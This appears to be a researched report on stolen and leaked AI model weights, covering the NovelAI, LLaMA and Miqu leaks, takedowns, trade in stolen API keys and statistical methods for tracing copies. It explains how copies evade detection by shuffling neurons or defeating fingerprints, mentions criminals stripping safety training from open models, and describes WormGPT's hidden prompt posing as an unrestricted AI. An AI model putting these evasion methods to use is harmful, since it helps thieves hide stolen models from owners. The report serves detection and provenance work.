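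The best-documented recent offer to sell a laboratory's files was for code. In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP advertised 450 repositories from the French company Mistral AI for about $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes the files as about five gigabytes of source code for training, testing and running models. At two bytes per weight, five gigabytes would hold 2.5 billion weights, about a third of the number in Mistral's first public model and a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. Mistral confirmed that the hackers had compromised a code-management system but said its core repositories were unaffected. TeamPCP promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week.

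Some incidents that headlines call model leaks did not expose model weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers people who reportedly guessed the online location of a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the guess drew on information from a breach at another company. They could send requests to Mythos, but Anthropic could still block them, which it could not do to someone who had the weights. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (OECD, 2026) reports that Anthropic also mistakenly published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. That code did not include the model.

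### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI sells subscriptions to models that generate stories and images. It launched an anime image generator on 3 October 2022, and three days later an intruder broke into its code repositories. The image model's weights soon appeared as a torrent (a peer-to-peer download), with links on the anonymous forum 4chan.

Users recognised the model because people who ran the leaked file at home reproduced images from the paid service. An image generator starts from random noise, which it computes from a number called a seed. Two people who use the same weights, seed, description and settings should therefore get nearly the same picture.

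NovelAI publicly acknowledged the breach the next day, but it could not recall the torrent. The developer of the most popular free program for running image models soon made it compatible with the leaked files. Stability AI, which had released the model that NovelAI had built on, responded by banning him from its chat community. Hobbyists also blended the leaked weights with other models' weights by averaging them, and several popular anime models on public hubs are widely thought to descend from the leaked weights.

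### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It published the code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence, so many people at different institutions had legitimate copies. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights, about 220 gigabytes in size, on 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

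LLaMA was easy to recognise because approved researchers could compare the torrent with the files Meta had sent them, and the two matched. The leak also spread openly. On the day the torrent appeared, someone proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended its policy of sharing the model with researchers. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face complied. Two weeks later it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the weights from another site. GitHub took the program down the next day, although it contained no weights.

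Copies remained easy to find. Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops, and universities had published improved versions. Meta had less reason to pursue copies after July 2023, when it released Llama 2, a successor whose weights almost anyone could download and use commercially.

### Miqu, January 2024

On 28 January 2024, an account named Miqu Dev uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face without saying where it came from. A link soon appeared on 4chan. The files were quantised, meaning they stored each weight with fewer bits to save space. The most precise version took up about 50 gigabytes, compared with 140 at full size.

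Users noticed that the model expected the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Its answers and test scores also resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through its online service. Users speculated about its origin for three days, until Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He added that it was an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2, and that the leaked version carried a watermark, a mark added to help recognise or trace copies.

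Mistral did not have the files removed, and they stayed on Hugging Face. Mensch joked on the model's page there that the uploader might consider giving credit. Other users downloaded the files, converted them to other formats and uploaded their own versions.

When a laboratory gives customers its model weights, it depends on their security as well as its own. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* now require customers with access to weights to protect them at least as strictly as their own comparable secrets, and to report any leak immediately, including when it happened and which model it affected. These terms let Mistral hold a customer responsible for a leak, but suing the customer would not delete the leaked copies.

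### How a copyright notice works

Meta's notice to GitHub used a procedure from the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under the Act, a website that hosts users' files is generally not liable for copyright infringement it does not know about if it promptly removes the material after a valid notice. The sender must identify the protected work and the exact location of the copy, give contact details, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and declare under penalty of perjury that it is authorised to act for the owner.

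The site then removes the file and tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake. Unless whoever sent the original notice goes to court, the site must restore the file between 10 and 14 working days after receiving the counter-notice. GitHub applies the same steps to code and publishes the notices it receives. When GitHub disables a repository, it does not automatically disable other users' copies, so the owner has to find those and list them in the notice too.

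A hub often cannot tell whether a takedown demand is justified. In October 2022, Runway, which had helped develop the image model Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 of the model on Hugging Face. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and demanded that Hugging Face remove it. Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed, so it marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI soon withdrew its demand, and the release turned out to be legitimate.

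US law has not settled whether copyright covers model weights. The answer depends largely on how much human choice went into them. A laboratory can argue that its staff chose the training data, the model's structure and the training method, and that the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright protects. The opposing argument is that nobody chose the individual numbers. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a telephone directory's ordinary listings were not protected, however much work had gone into collecting them, so spending $100 million on training does not by itself create copyright. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a protected work needs a human author. That case concerned a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, so the court did not decide whether people's choices during training are enough.

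European law has a separate right for databases, which protects a large investment in collecting existing data. It probably does little to protect weights, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2004 that investment in creating data does not count, and training creates the weights. With Miqu, Mistral had started from Meta's model, so even if weights are protected, it could have claimed only what it had added.

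A doubtful copyright claim can still get stolen weights removed when the thief is anonymous. The site avoids the risk of liability by removing the file, and a thief who sends a counter-notice must give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction. The weakness of the claim matters more when the uploader is a known programmer willing to fight. A laboratory can also cite the site's terms of use or seek a court order to protect a trade secret, but the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has no notice procedure for trade secrets.

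### Why a torrent is so hard to remove

For each piece of the file, a torrent's description lists a hash, which is a short number computed from that piece's contents. The magnet link that people post contains a hash of the whole description, so a downloader's software can check every piece it receives from other users. The software sends the pieces it already has to others while it downloads the rest. The original uploader can disconnect once the other users have every piece between them.

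The owner can ask websites to remove the link and search engines to hide it, but people can post the link again because it is only a line of text. Removing the file itself would mean reaching everyone who has it. Suppose that 100 people have a complete copy and that each independently has a 95 per cent chance of deleting it for good. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%

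Torrents give investigators some useful evidence. A magnet link leads to the same files wherever someone posts it, so investigators can search for that exact link. Anyone who joins the download can also see the internet addresses of the people sharing the files at that moment, though many hide their real address. Developers also release weights by torrent, so a torrent alone is not a sign of theft. 404 Media reports that Mistral released its first model, Mistral-7B, by posting a magnet link on social media.

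### Stolen accounts are a larger market

Criminals trade much more in access to models that stay on their owners' computers than in stolen weights. They steal passwords or API keys, the secret codes that programs send with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). According to Greig, investigators at Google's security company Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some organisations lost $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

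LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 per cent off, a discount at which a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Techzine reports that average prices per account doubled in 2026.

The security firm Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that one seller offered a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, which includes no model of its own. The customer pastes in stolen API keys and sets a spending limit, and the keys' owners pay for the attacks.

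The trade in stolen keys helps explain why offers of stolen weights are rare. A criminal who buys a key needs only a laptop to use it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would barely fit in the memory of an eight-chip B300 server. Sellers in Shenzhen have quoted $3 million for such a server. Criminals who want a model without supervision can also download one legally, and Bitsight found that skilled forum members were increasingly discussing open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek. Some remove the safety training themselves. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, which covers a study by the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University, reports an estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. Stolen weights would therefore lose much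 of their value to ordinary criminals within about a year.

Advertisements that mention "Claude access" or "GPT account" are usually part of this trade. The provider can cancel the key and examine its logs, but neither step would affect a buyer who had the weights.

### Copying a model from its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Techzine reports that distillation campaigns against Google's models sometimes exceeded 100 million prompts. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude through large networks of accounts, and the OECD's summary calls this "model theft".

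A distilled model is a new file with different weights, and it may differ from the original in size and structure. Comparing the two files would not reveal a copy, because the rival did not copy the original's weights. The original's owner can object that the rival broke its terms of service, and it has logs of the rival's questions as evidence. But a model hub that receives a distilled model has little evidence besides the owner's accusation and any patterns in the model's answers that point to the original.

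### Why a thief might never advertise

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers into five levels of ability, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies working on a top priority. A government that stole weights would probably want to study or use them, and selling copies would reveal the theft and share the advantage. The attackers best able to steal a leading laboratory's weights are therefore among the least likely to advertise them. A commercial thief might also prefer one private buyer, who would pay more for weights that nobody else had. Another thief might offer to stay silent if the victim paid, as TeamPCP did with Mistral, and a victim that paid would have no reason to mention it.

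This limits how much anyone can conclude from an absence of listings. Suppose that the chance of a theft in a given year is 20 per cent, and that a thief would advertise publicly in one case out of ten. Both figures are invented. If a perfect monitor found no advertisement all year, the chance that a theft had happened would be:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.18 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 18%

The year without listings would lower the estimate by less than two percentage points. If thieves advertised eight times out of ten, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. Chip smugglers are closer to that higher rate because they need buyers for their stock. The three historical leaks also show that a search for sales can miss weights that someone gives away.

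### False offers

A seller who claims to have a secret model may be offering a freely available one. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) describes how Positive Technologies and ITMO examined a service sold as WormGPT, which was advertised as an AI built for hacking. The researchers examined its leaked source code and found that it ran on Mistral-7B. The model had hidden instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions, according to Kommersant, and mostly summarised public articles about security. It could not write viruses that change their own code, although the seller advertised this ability. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

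That service sold access to a disguised model and did not claim to have stolen weights, but the same trick would work with a weights file. A scammer could rename an open-weight model, train it briefly to describe itself differently, and offer it as a laboratory's unreleased system. The victims would be unlikely to complain. One analyst told Vedomosti that people who buy hacking tools rarely ask the police to get their money back.

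Previously leaked material can also resurface and look like a new theft. In September 2026, someone offered Mistral code for sale, and Mistral denied that it had been hacked again. The code closely resembled what had leaked in May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026).

A live chat demonstration is weak evidence that a seller has stolen weights, because the seller could be secretly passing each question to the laboratory's real service through a stolen API key and returning its genuine answers. To test the claim, a buyer or investigator needs at least part of the file and someone who can compare it with the laboratory's own copy.

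## How a file is shown to contain stolen weights

An investigator with the whole suspect file and access to the owner's original can start by comparing their hashes, which are short numbers computed from the files' contents. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit number, so two different files will practically never match by accident. A hub can check each upload's hash against a list of hashes of stolen files in a fraction of a second, and nobody can rebuild the weights from the list.

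A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't rule out that a file contains stolen weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Storing the weights with fewer bits also changes the hash, even if the model works almost as well. A list with only the hash of the original miqu file would have missed all the converted versions that followed. An owner can add hashes for the most common conversions, but cannot anticipate every way someone might retrain the model.

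### Why shuffled neurons hide a copy

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so an investigator can look for files that closely match the original rather than identical copies. The simplest measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the investigator multiplies each weight in one file by the weight in the same position in the other, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two files' magnitudes. A file's magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 1 for identical files and near 0 for unrelated ones.

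This works well until someone tries to hide the copy. Consider a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons between the input and the output. Neuron A multiplies the input by 3 and neuron B multiplies it by −1. Each passes on its result only if it is positive. The output is twice A's result plus five times B's:

output = 2 × max(0, 3*x*) + 5 × max(0, −*x*)

An input of 1 gives an output of 6, and an input of −1 gives 5. Listing neuron B before neuron A doesn't change these outputs, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But it changes the order of the weights in the file from (3, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 3, 5, 2), and the cosine similarity of the two lists is 14 ÷ 39, or about 0.36. Someone who compared the lists without accounting for the reordering could wrongly conclude that the networks have little in common, although they give the same output for every input.

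LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, and a short program can shuffle them all without training. Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In every case, the cosine similarity to the original model fell by more than 93 per cent.

The solution is to compare a quantity that shuffling doesn't change. In the small network, multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × 5 = 1, whichever order the neurons are in. The total also stays the same if someone tries to disguise the copy by doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight. In a real model, the same calculation multiplies two large matrices. For LLaMA-2-7B, it produces nearly 17 million numbers per layer instead of one, so unrelated models are very unlikely to match.

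Thakur and Khoury's method compares these products layer by layer. All trained language models share a similar pattern in these products because each layer learns a correction to its input. The method subtracts that pattern, then averages the cosine similarities of what remains. The researchers compared LLaMA-2-7B with three known descendants. Its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. None of seven independently trained models with a compatible structure scored above 0.0004.

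That gap is convincing but hard to turn into a probability. The method counts a suspect as related if it scores higher than every independent model tested. With seven independent models, an unrelated eighth would score highest by luck one time in eight, so the formal chance of a false match could be as high as 12.5 per cent. Testing more independent models would lower this figure, but few companies train models of exactly the same shape.

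The researchers also made their own small models, with about 30 million weights each, so that they knew every model's history.

| What happened to the original model | Number of pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored with 8 or 6 bits per weight | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30 to 70 per cent of weights set to zero | 9 | 0.937 |
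| Distilled into a new model | 3 | 0.002 |
| None (independently trained model) | 21 | 0.003 |

The distilled models scored no higher than strangers, which is the right result for finding stolen weights, since distillation copies none.

Thakur and Khoury also tried to suppress the score in a simpler kind of network. The network's performance fell by about 1.5 per cent when they lowered the score to the threshold, and by 12 per cent when they pushed it reliably below. Many thieves would accept the smaller loss. Nobody knows whether a large language model's performance would fall by similar amounts.

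### Testing whether two models are independent

A court or a hub would prefer a stated chance of error to a similarity score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) derives that chance of error from the way training begins. A program first fills the model with random numbers, so the order of its neurons is random. If someone fine-tuned one model from another, each neuron should still resemble the one in the same position, whereas neurons in matching positions have no special connection if the two models started from separate random numbers.

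The test pairs each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether the two neurons in each pair are in the same position. If two unrelated models had ten neurons each, all ten pairs would match by chance once in 3,628,800 (10!) cases. The test then computes a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least as well as these two do.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the structure of Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value below about 10<sup>−308</sup>, the limit of the software's ordinary arithmetic. One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments). The test also confirmed that miqu was derived from Llama-2-70B.

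A thief can also defeat this version by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning, so the researchers built a more robust one. Each neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up" weights. As far as the researchers can tell, shuffling one set without shuffling the other in the same way changes the model's answers. The robust test therefore matches the two models' neurons twice, once by the results of their gate weights on sample text and once by the results of their up weights. The two matchings agree only by chance if the models are unrelated, but they agree for a disguised copy whatever order its neurons are in.

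The robust test again found all 69 related pairs. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be, though there is no mathematical guarantee that they are p-values. The researchers then replaced layers of Vicuna, one at a time, with layers twice as wide that they had trained from scratch to do the same job. The test still linked each altered model to Llama 2.

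The researchers also checked for false matches where these seemed most likely, by training two OLMo models on the same data in different orders and from different starting weights. At four stages of training, the robust test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last would count as a match at the 5 per cent threshold common in science, so a hub would need a much stricter one. A stricter threshold would still detect related pairs, because their p-values were many orders of magnitude lower.

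Another way to hide a copy is to put the weights into a model with a different number or size of layers. *FNF* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on a model's internal activity, notes that most existing methods can't be used on such copies because they assume both models have the same structure. Thakur and Khoury's score has this limitation, but the robust independence test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another. Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

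### Screening millions of files

Most models on a hub have unclear origins, even when no theft is involved. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and that more than 60 per cent of its models had no documented parent model. Downloading every model in full for comparison would take far too long.

The free tool modelDNA reads only samples of a model's weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it fetches 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file, which takes about two minutes. It picks the positions with a formula that uses no secret, so it always samples two models of the same shape at the same positions. It then compares these samples, along with some summary statistics, and reports a match only if the estimated probability of a match is at least 90 per cent.

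Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 public models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent every time and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. But a tool with a false-match rate of 2.8 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no false matches in 107 comparisons. At that rate, comparing 2.9 million files with one stolen model would produce about 80,000 false matches. The real rate is probably much lower, since the closest unrelated pair reached only 66 per cent, but the test is too small to show how much lower.

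The tool still works after some common conversions. A Mistral model stored at about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 to its full-size parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model. At that precision, the tool cannot tell a compressed copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. It can also estimate the proportions of the models in a blend, which would help with blends like those made from NovelAI's leaked weights. For one published blend of three models at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But someone has to supply the list of possible source models, and the tool still classed this blend as ambiguous because two of the three were so alike.

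Most of modelDNA's measurements fail when a model's neurons are shuffled. The best remaining measurement uses singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. These values do not depend on the order of the neurons.

Cruder statistics can mislead, and one led to a public dispute in 2025. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by an anonymous group called HonestAGI, measures how widely the weights in each layer are spread around their average, then compares between models how that spread changes from the first layer to the last. Shuffling does not affect it, but very different weights can have the same spread. For example, 1, 2 and 3 are as spread out as 11, 12 and 13. By this measure, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

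According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days over Pangu's similarity score of 0.927 with Qwen before anyone compared it with the scores for unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Pangu's score was well above that range, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) has since found that coarse summaries of this kind often fail to tell models apart. Qwen's weights were also public, so a correct match would have shown undisclosed reuse rather than theft of secret weights.

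### Recognising a model by its answers

Someone can run stolen weights as an online service without showing anyone the file. An investigator can then only ask the model questions, which gives much weaker evidence than examining the file. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes ZeroPrint, a method that changes a few words in a question and measures how the answer changes. The idea is that a model's sensitivity to small changes is more distinctive than its answers.

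ZeroPrint's test set contained 149 models built from seven public ones by fine-tuning, blending, distillation and other means. With 200 questions per model and a threshold that wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, ZeroPrint recognised 36.6 per cent of related pairs. Four other question-and-answer methods recognised between 23 and 33 per cent, and a method with access to the models' internal activity recognised 63.4 per cent. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 online services ran a stolen model, ZeroPrint would flag about four of those 10 services and about ten of the others.

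*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports much better results, with 90 to 95 per cent precision and 80 to 90 per cent recall on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Those models had at most 4 billion weights, and the study looked for lighter changes such as fine-tuning, which probably made the task easier. The method's precision would also be lower on a real hub, where very few models would descend from any particular stolen file.

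Two models can also give similar answers when neither was copied from the other. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that independent models trained on similar data sometimes behave more alike than a model and its descendant. They therefore test for traces of the random order in which the owner trained the model on its texts, which only a descendant could have inherited.

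A language model assigns slightly higher probability to texts from late in its training than to earlier ones. To test a suspect model, the owner measures the probability it assigns to each text in a sample of the training data and checks whether later texts score higher. An independent model may have been trained on the same texts, but its probabilities cannot depend on the order that the owner chose at random. The owner can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the chance that an independent model would show a pattern at least as strong. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights, the p-value was about 10<sup>−8</sup> or less in all but six cases.

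For this test, the owner must have kept a full record of the training order and be willing to show some of the training texts to the suspect. The test works best if the service reveals the probability of each word, although the owner can estimate these from repeated answers. If the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote, one variant needs a few hundred tokens, but the owner must repeat the end of the training several times in a different order. For a model that cost $100 million to train, repeating the last 1 per cent would cost about $1 million each time.

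An owner can train a model in advance to be easier to recognise. Older schemes train it to give a strange reply to a secret question. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, tested two of these schemes and found that fine-tuning or heavy pruning usually destroyed the fingerprints. Their own scheme puts a faint signal in every answer of a chosen kind, in this case any answer in French. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step of generation, and the owner trains the model to favour green ones slightly.

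The owner then collects many French answers and counts the green tokens. If half the tokens would be green by chance, the expected count in 10,000 tokens is 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. A count of 5,300 is six standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in a billion trials. With 200,000 tokens, a green share of only 50.7 per cent would be equally strong evidence, so the owner can make up for a weakened signal by asking more questions.

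Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and tested them against 30 kinds of alteration or disguise, including fine-tuning on French conversations and paraphrasing the answers. They detected the mark every time, using about 1,000 questions at a total cost of roughly $0.20, and never detected it in the unmarked originals. A thief who learned which subject carried the mark could refuse all questions about it, though losing French would make the service less useful. A mark that survives ordinary alterations can also still fail against a determined opponent. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

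Even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't show that a seller has the weights, because the answers may come from the laboratory's own service through a stolen API key. To tell the difference, the laboratory can search its logs for the test questions, or mark the model behind its public service differently from the copies it stores elsewhere.

### Marks that identify one copy

If every copy carries the same mark, the owner can recognise a leaked file but not tell where it came from. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark that could identify the source. It holds a 128-bit message, enough to specify a time and a particular data centre or server. The owner hides each bit by slightly raising or lowering randomly chosen weights in one layer, following a secret pattern. To read the bit later, the owner checks whether those weights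 are still shifted in that pattern. Extra check bits let the owner recover the message even if some bits have flipped.

Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the bits were wrong, and the researchers recovered the whole message. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The fine-tuning was also very light. Llemma, which the independence test still detected, had been trained further on about 600,000 times as many tokens.

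An owner can use similar marks to tell which customer or partner a leaked copy came from. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to federated training, in which several organisations improve a shared model without pooling their data. A central server gives each organisation a copy with its own hidden response to certain questions, so the owner can trace a leaked copy by questioning it, without seeing the file. The researchers identified the source in nearly 100 per cent of tests, including after fine-tuning, pruning and storage with fewer bits. The marks typically made the models 1 to 2 per cent worse at their main task.

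*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, describes marking each client's copy of a model by shuffling its weights into a different arrangement. This takes no training and doesn't change how the model behaves. However, anyone who knows about the mark can shuffle the weights again, so it is more likely to catch a careless client than a professional thief. Two clients could also compare their copies to locate the marks.

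### The chance of a false match

Watermarks have one great advantage over similarity scores, which is that the owner can calculate how often they will match by luck. Suppose a watermark has 64 bits and an investigator reads 64 bits from a suspect file, of which 58 agree. For an unrelated model, each bit has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. If the bits are independent, the chance that at least 58 agree is the number of ways to have six or fewer wrong bits, divided by the number of possible 64-bit messages:

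83,278,001 ÷ 2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

A hub that scanned two million unrelated models would get, on average, about 0.000009 false matches (2,000,000 × 4.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>). If the owner had given each of 1,000 customers a different mark and the hub checked for all of them, the average would rise to about 0.009, so a match would still almost certainly be real.

These figures depend heavily on the bits being independent. If a design flaw made them match or mismatch together in 16 blocks of four, a file would have at least 58 matches whenever no more than one block was wrong. The chance of that is 17 ÷ 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 1 in 3,900, so the same scan would produce about 520 false matches.

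An owner can guarantee independence by choosing all 64 bits at random and keeping them secret. An unrelated model then matches each bit half the time, whatever patterns are in its weights. A message that spells out a date and a server name is not random, and check bits depend on the bits they protect. An owner whose message has either problem should use a random code number instead and keep a private list of what each number means, or measure the false-match rate on many unrelated models.

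### Checking a hub's files without revealing the original

A laboratory that suspects a theft will not want to send its secret weights to a hub for comparison. It can safely send hashes, which are enough to block exact re-uploads. To find altered copies, it could send a fingerprint like modelDNA's, which is about 1.5 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of a 7-billion-weight model. The hub would sample the same positions in each uploaded file and compare the samples with the fingerprint.

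The fingerprint contains far too few of the real weight values to run the model, but it reveals the number and size of the layers, which many laboratories keep secret. A thief who obtained the fingerprint would also know which weights to alter. The laboratory could reduce that risk by using a secret key to choose which positions to sample. modelDNA's database covers only 37 published base models, so the tool could not recognise a secret model unless the owner supplied a fingerprint.

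The hub could also send fingerprints of suspicious uploads to the laboratory. The laboratory would not have to share its secrets, but the hub would be giving a competitor information about its users' files, some of them private. The hub would also have to trust the laboratory to report the result accurately. Alternatively, a neutral examiner could receive both fingerprints and report only whether they matched.

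More thorough comparisons need more access to the original model. Thakur and Khoury's layer products for LLaMA-2-7B come to over 500 million numbers, which is too much of a secret model to hand over, and the robust independence test requires running both models. An examiner could run these tests on a computer that the laboratory controls, bringing in the suspect file and taking out only the score. Since this is slow, it makes sense to check the hash of every upload, compare fingerprints only for files of a plausible size and shape, and fully examine only the few that match.

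The laboratory should keep its watermark keys to itself or leave them with the examiner, because anyone who has a key can find the marked weights and change them. The hub would supply either the file or just the weights at a long list of positions, with the marked positions hidden among decoys.

### What a match leaves open

A strong match shows that two models are connected, but not that either was stolen. Thakur and Khoury call their score "not a legal determination". The score is the same whichever model came first, so it cannot show which model was copied from the other. modelDNA's reports state only that the weights are statistically consistent with derivation from a named model.

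Two models can have similar weights because they share an ancestor, and this is the easiest innocent explanation to miss. Miqu descends from Llama 2, so it would match every other model built from Llama 2, including legal ones. An investigator can check by subtracting the public ancestor's weights from both models and comparing only what each developer changed. Suppose the ancestor has the weights (10, 10), the secret model (11, 10) and the suspect (10, 11). The secret model and the suspect have a cosine similarity of 0.995, which looks like copying. But the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of zero.

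Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate training runs usually produce nearly unrelated changes. There are exceptions, such as two models in the three-way blend whose changes from their common ancestor had a correlation of 0.987. Developers who start from the same model and use overlapping data may also produce similar changes, so a court would want figures for other models with the same ancestor.

An owner needs dated records to show which model came first. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that a dishonest person could add a fingerprint to someone else's model and claim to have made it. They expect a legal claim to need further evidence, such as training-data records, computing logs or electricity bills. Intermediate versions saved during training would also help, because a thief with only the finished file cannot easily invent a convincing history. An owner can also deposit a hash of the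 finished weights with a third party before releasing the model. This proves, without revealing the weights, that the owner had them by that date.

To decide whether reuse was licensed, a court would have to see from the contracts which version the owner supplied, to whom, and whether the licence let the recipient retrain it or pass it on. The owner's access logs can show who else downloaded that version. A customer-specific watermark narrows the search to one customer's copy, but it cannot show whether an employee posted the file, as apparently happened with miqu, or a hacker took it from the customer's server.

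## How other goods are traced, compared with chips and weights

Police, phone companies and pharmacies already run the kind of registers that people have only proposed for chips and stolen weights. A register helps if someone recorded the object before it disappeared and a later buyer or user has to check the record. Art, phones, medicines and wildlife products meet these conditions to very different degrees.

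### Artworks

A painting has no serial number, so police identify it by its description. The usual format is Object ID, which the Getty Information Institute launched in 1997 after collecting more than 1,000 survey responses from 84 countries. The International Council of Museums guide *Object ID* lists nine things to record: the type of object, materials and techniques, measurements, inscriptions and markings, distinguishing features, title, subject, date or period, and maker. The owner also photographs the object, writes a short description and keeps the record somewhere safe. Distinguishing features such as scratches can usually separate two casts of the same bronze, which may share a title, maker and size.

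No authority issues the description, and any collector can write one. But INTERPOL accepts entries to its *Stolen Works of Art Database* only from its national offices and a few partners, such as UNESCO, and only for fully identifiable objects. The database has almost 57,000 items.

INTERPOL's *ID-Art mobile app* is free, needs no login, and compares a photograph of an object with the pictures in INTERPOL's database of stolen art. Italian and Dutch police took part in the pilot, which identified two stolen sculptures in Italy and two paintings in Amsterdam, according to ArtReview's *Interpol launches app to track stolen art*.

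Buyers also have a legal reason to search. Under the UNIDROIT Convention, a 1995 treaty on stolen and illegally exported cultural objects, buyers who have to return a stolen work can claim compensation only if they took reasonable care, and consulting a register helps show that they did. The app timestamps saved manual searches so that buyers can use them as evidence. But a dishonest dealer can also show customers a search that found no match, even though this proves only that nobody has registered the object as stolen.

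Missing records are the main weakness. ICOM reports that police and customs officers hand museums and ministries large numbers of recovered objects that nobody can return, because no documents identify the owners. Antiquities that looters dig up are even harder to trace, because nobody had seen them for centuries and no photographs of them exist from before the theft. The ICOM Observatory, which tracks the illicit trade in cultural goods, put INTERPOL's database at just over 41,000 items in June 2013, so it has grown by only about 1,200 items a year since then. Italy's Carabinieri have more than a million stolen objects in their national database. Neither total shows how many objects the registers have helped to recover.

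### Phones

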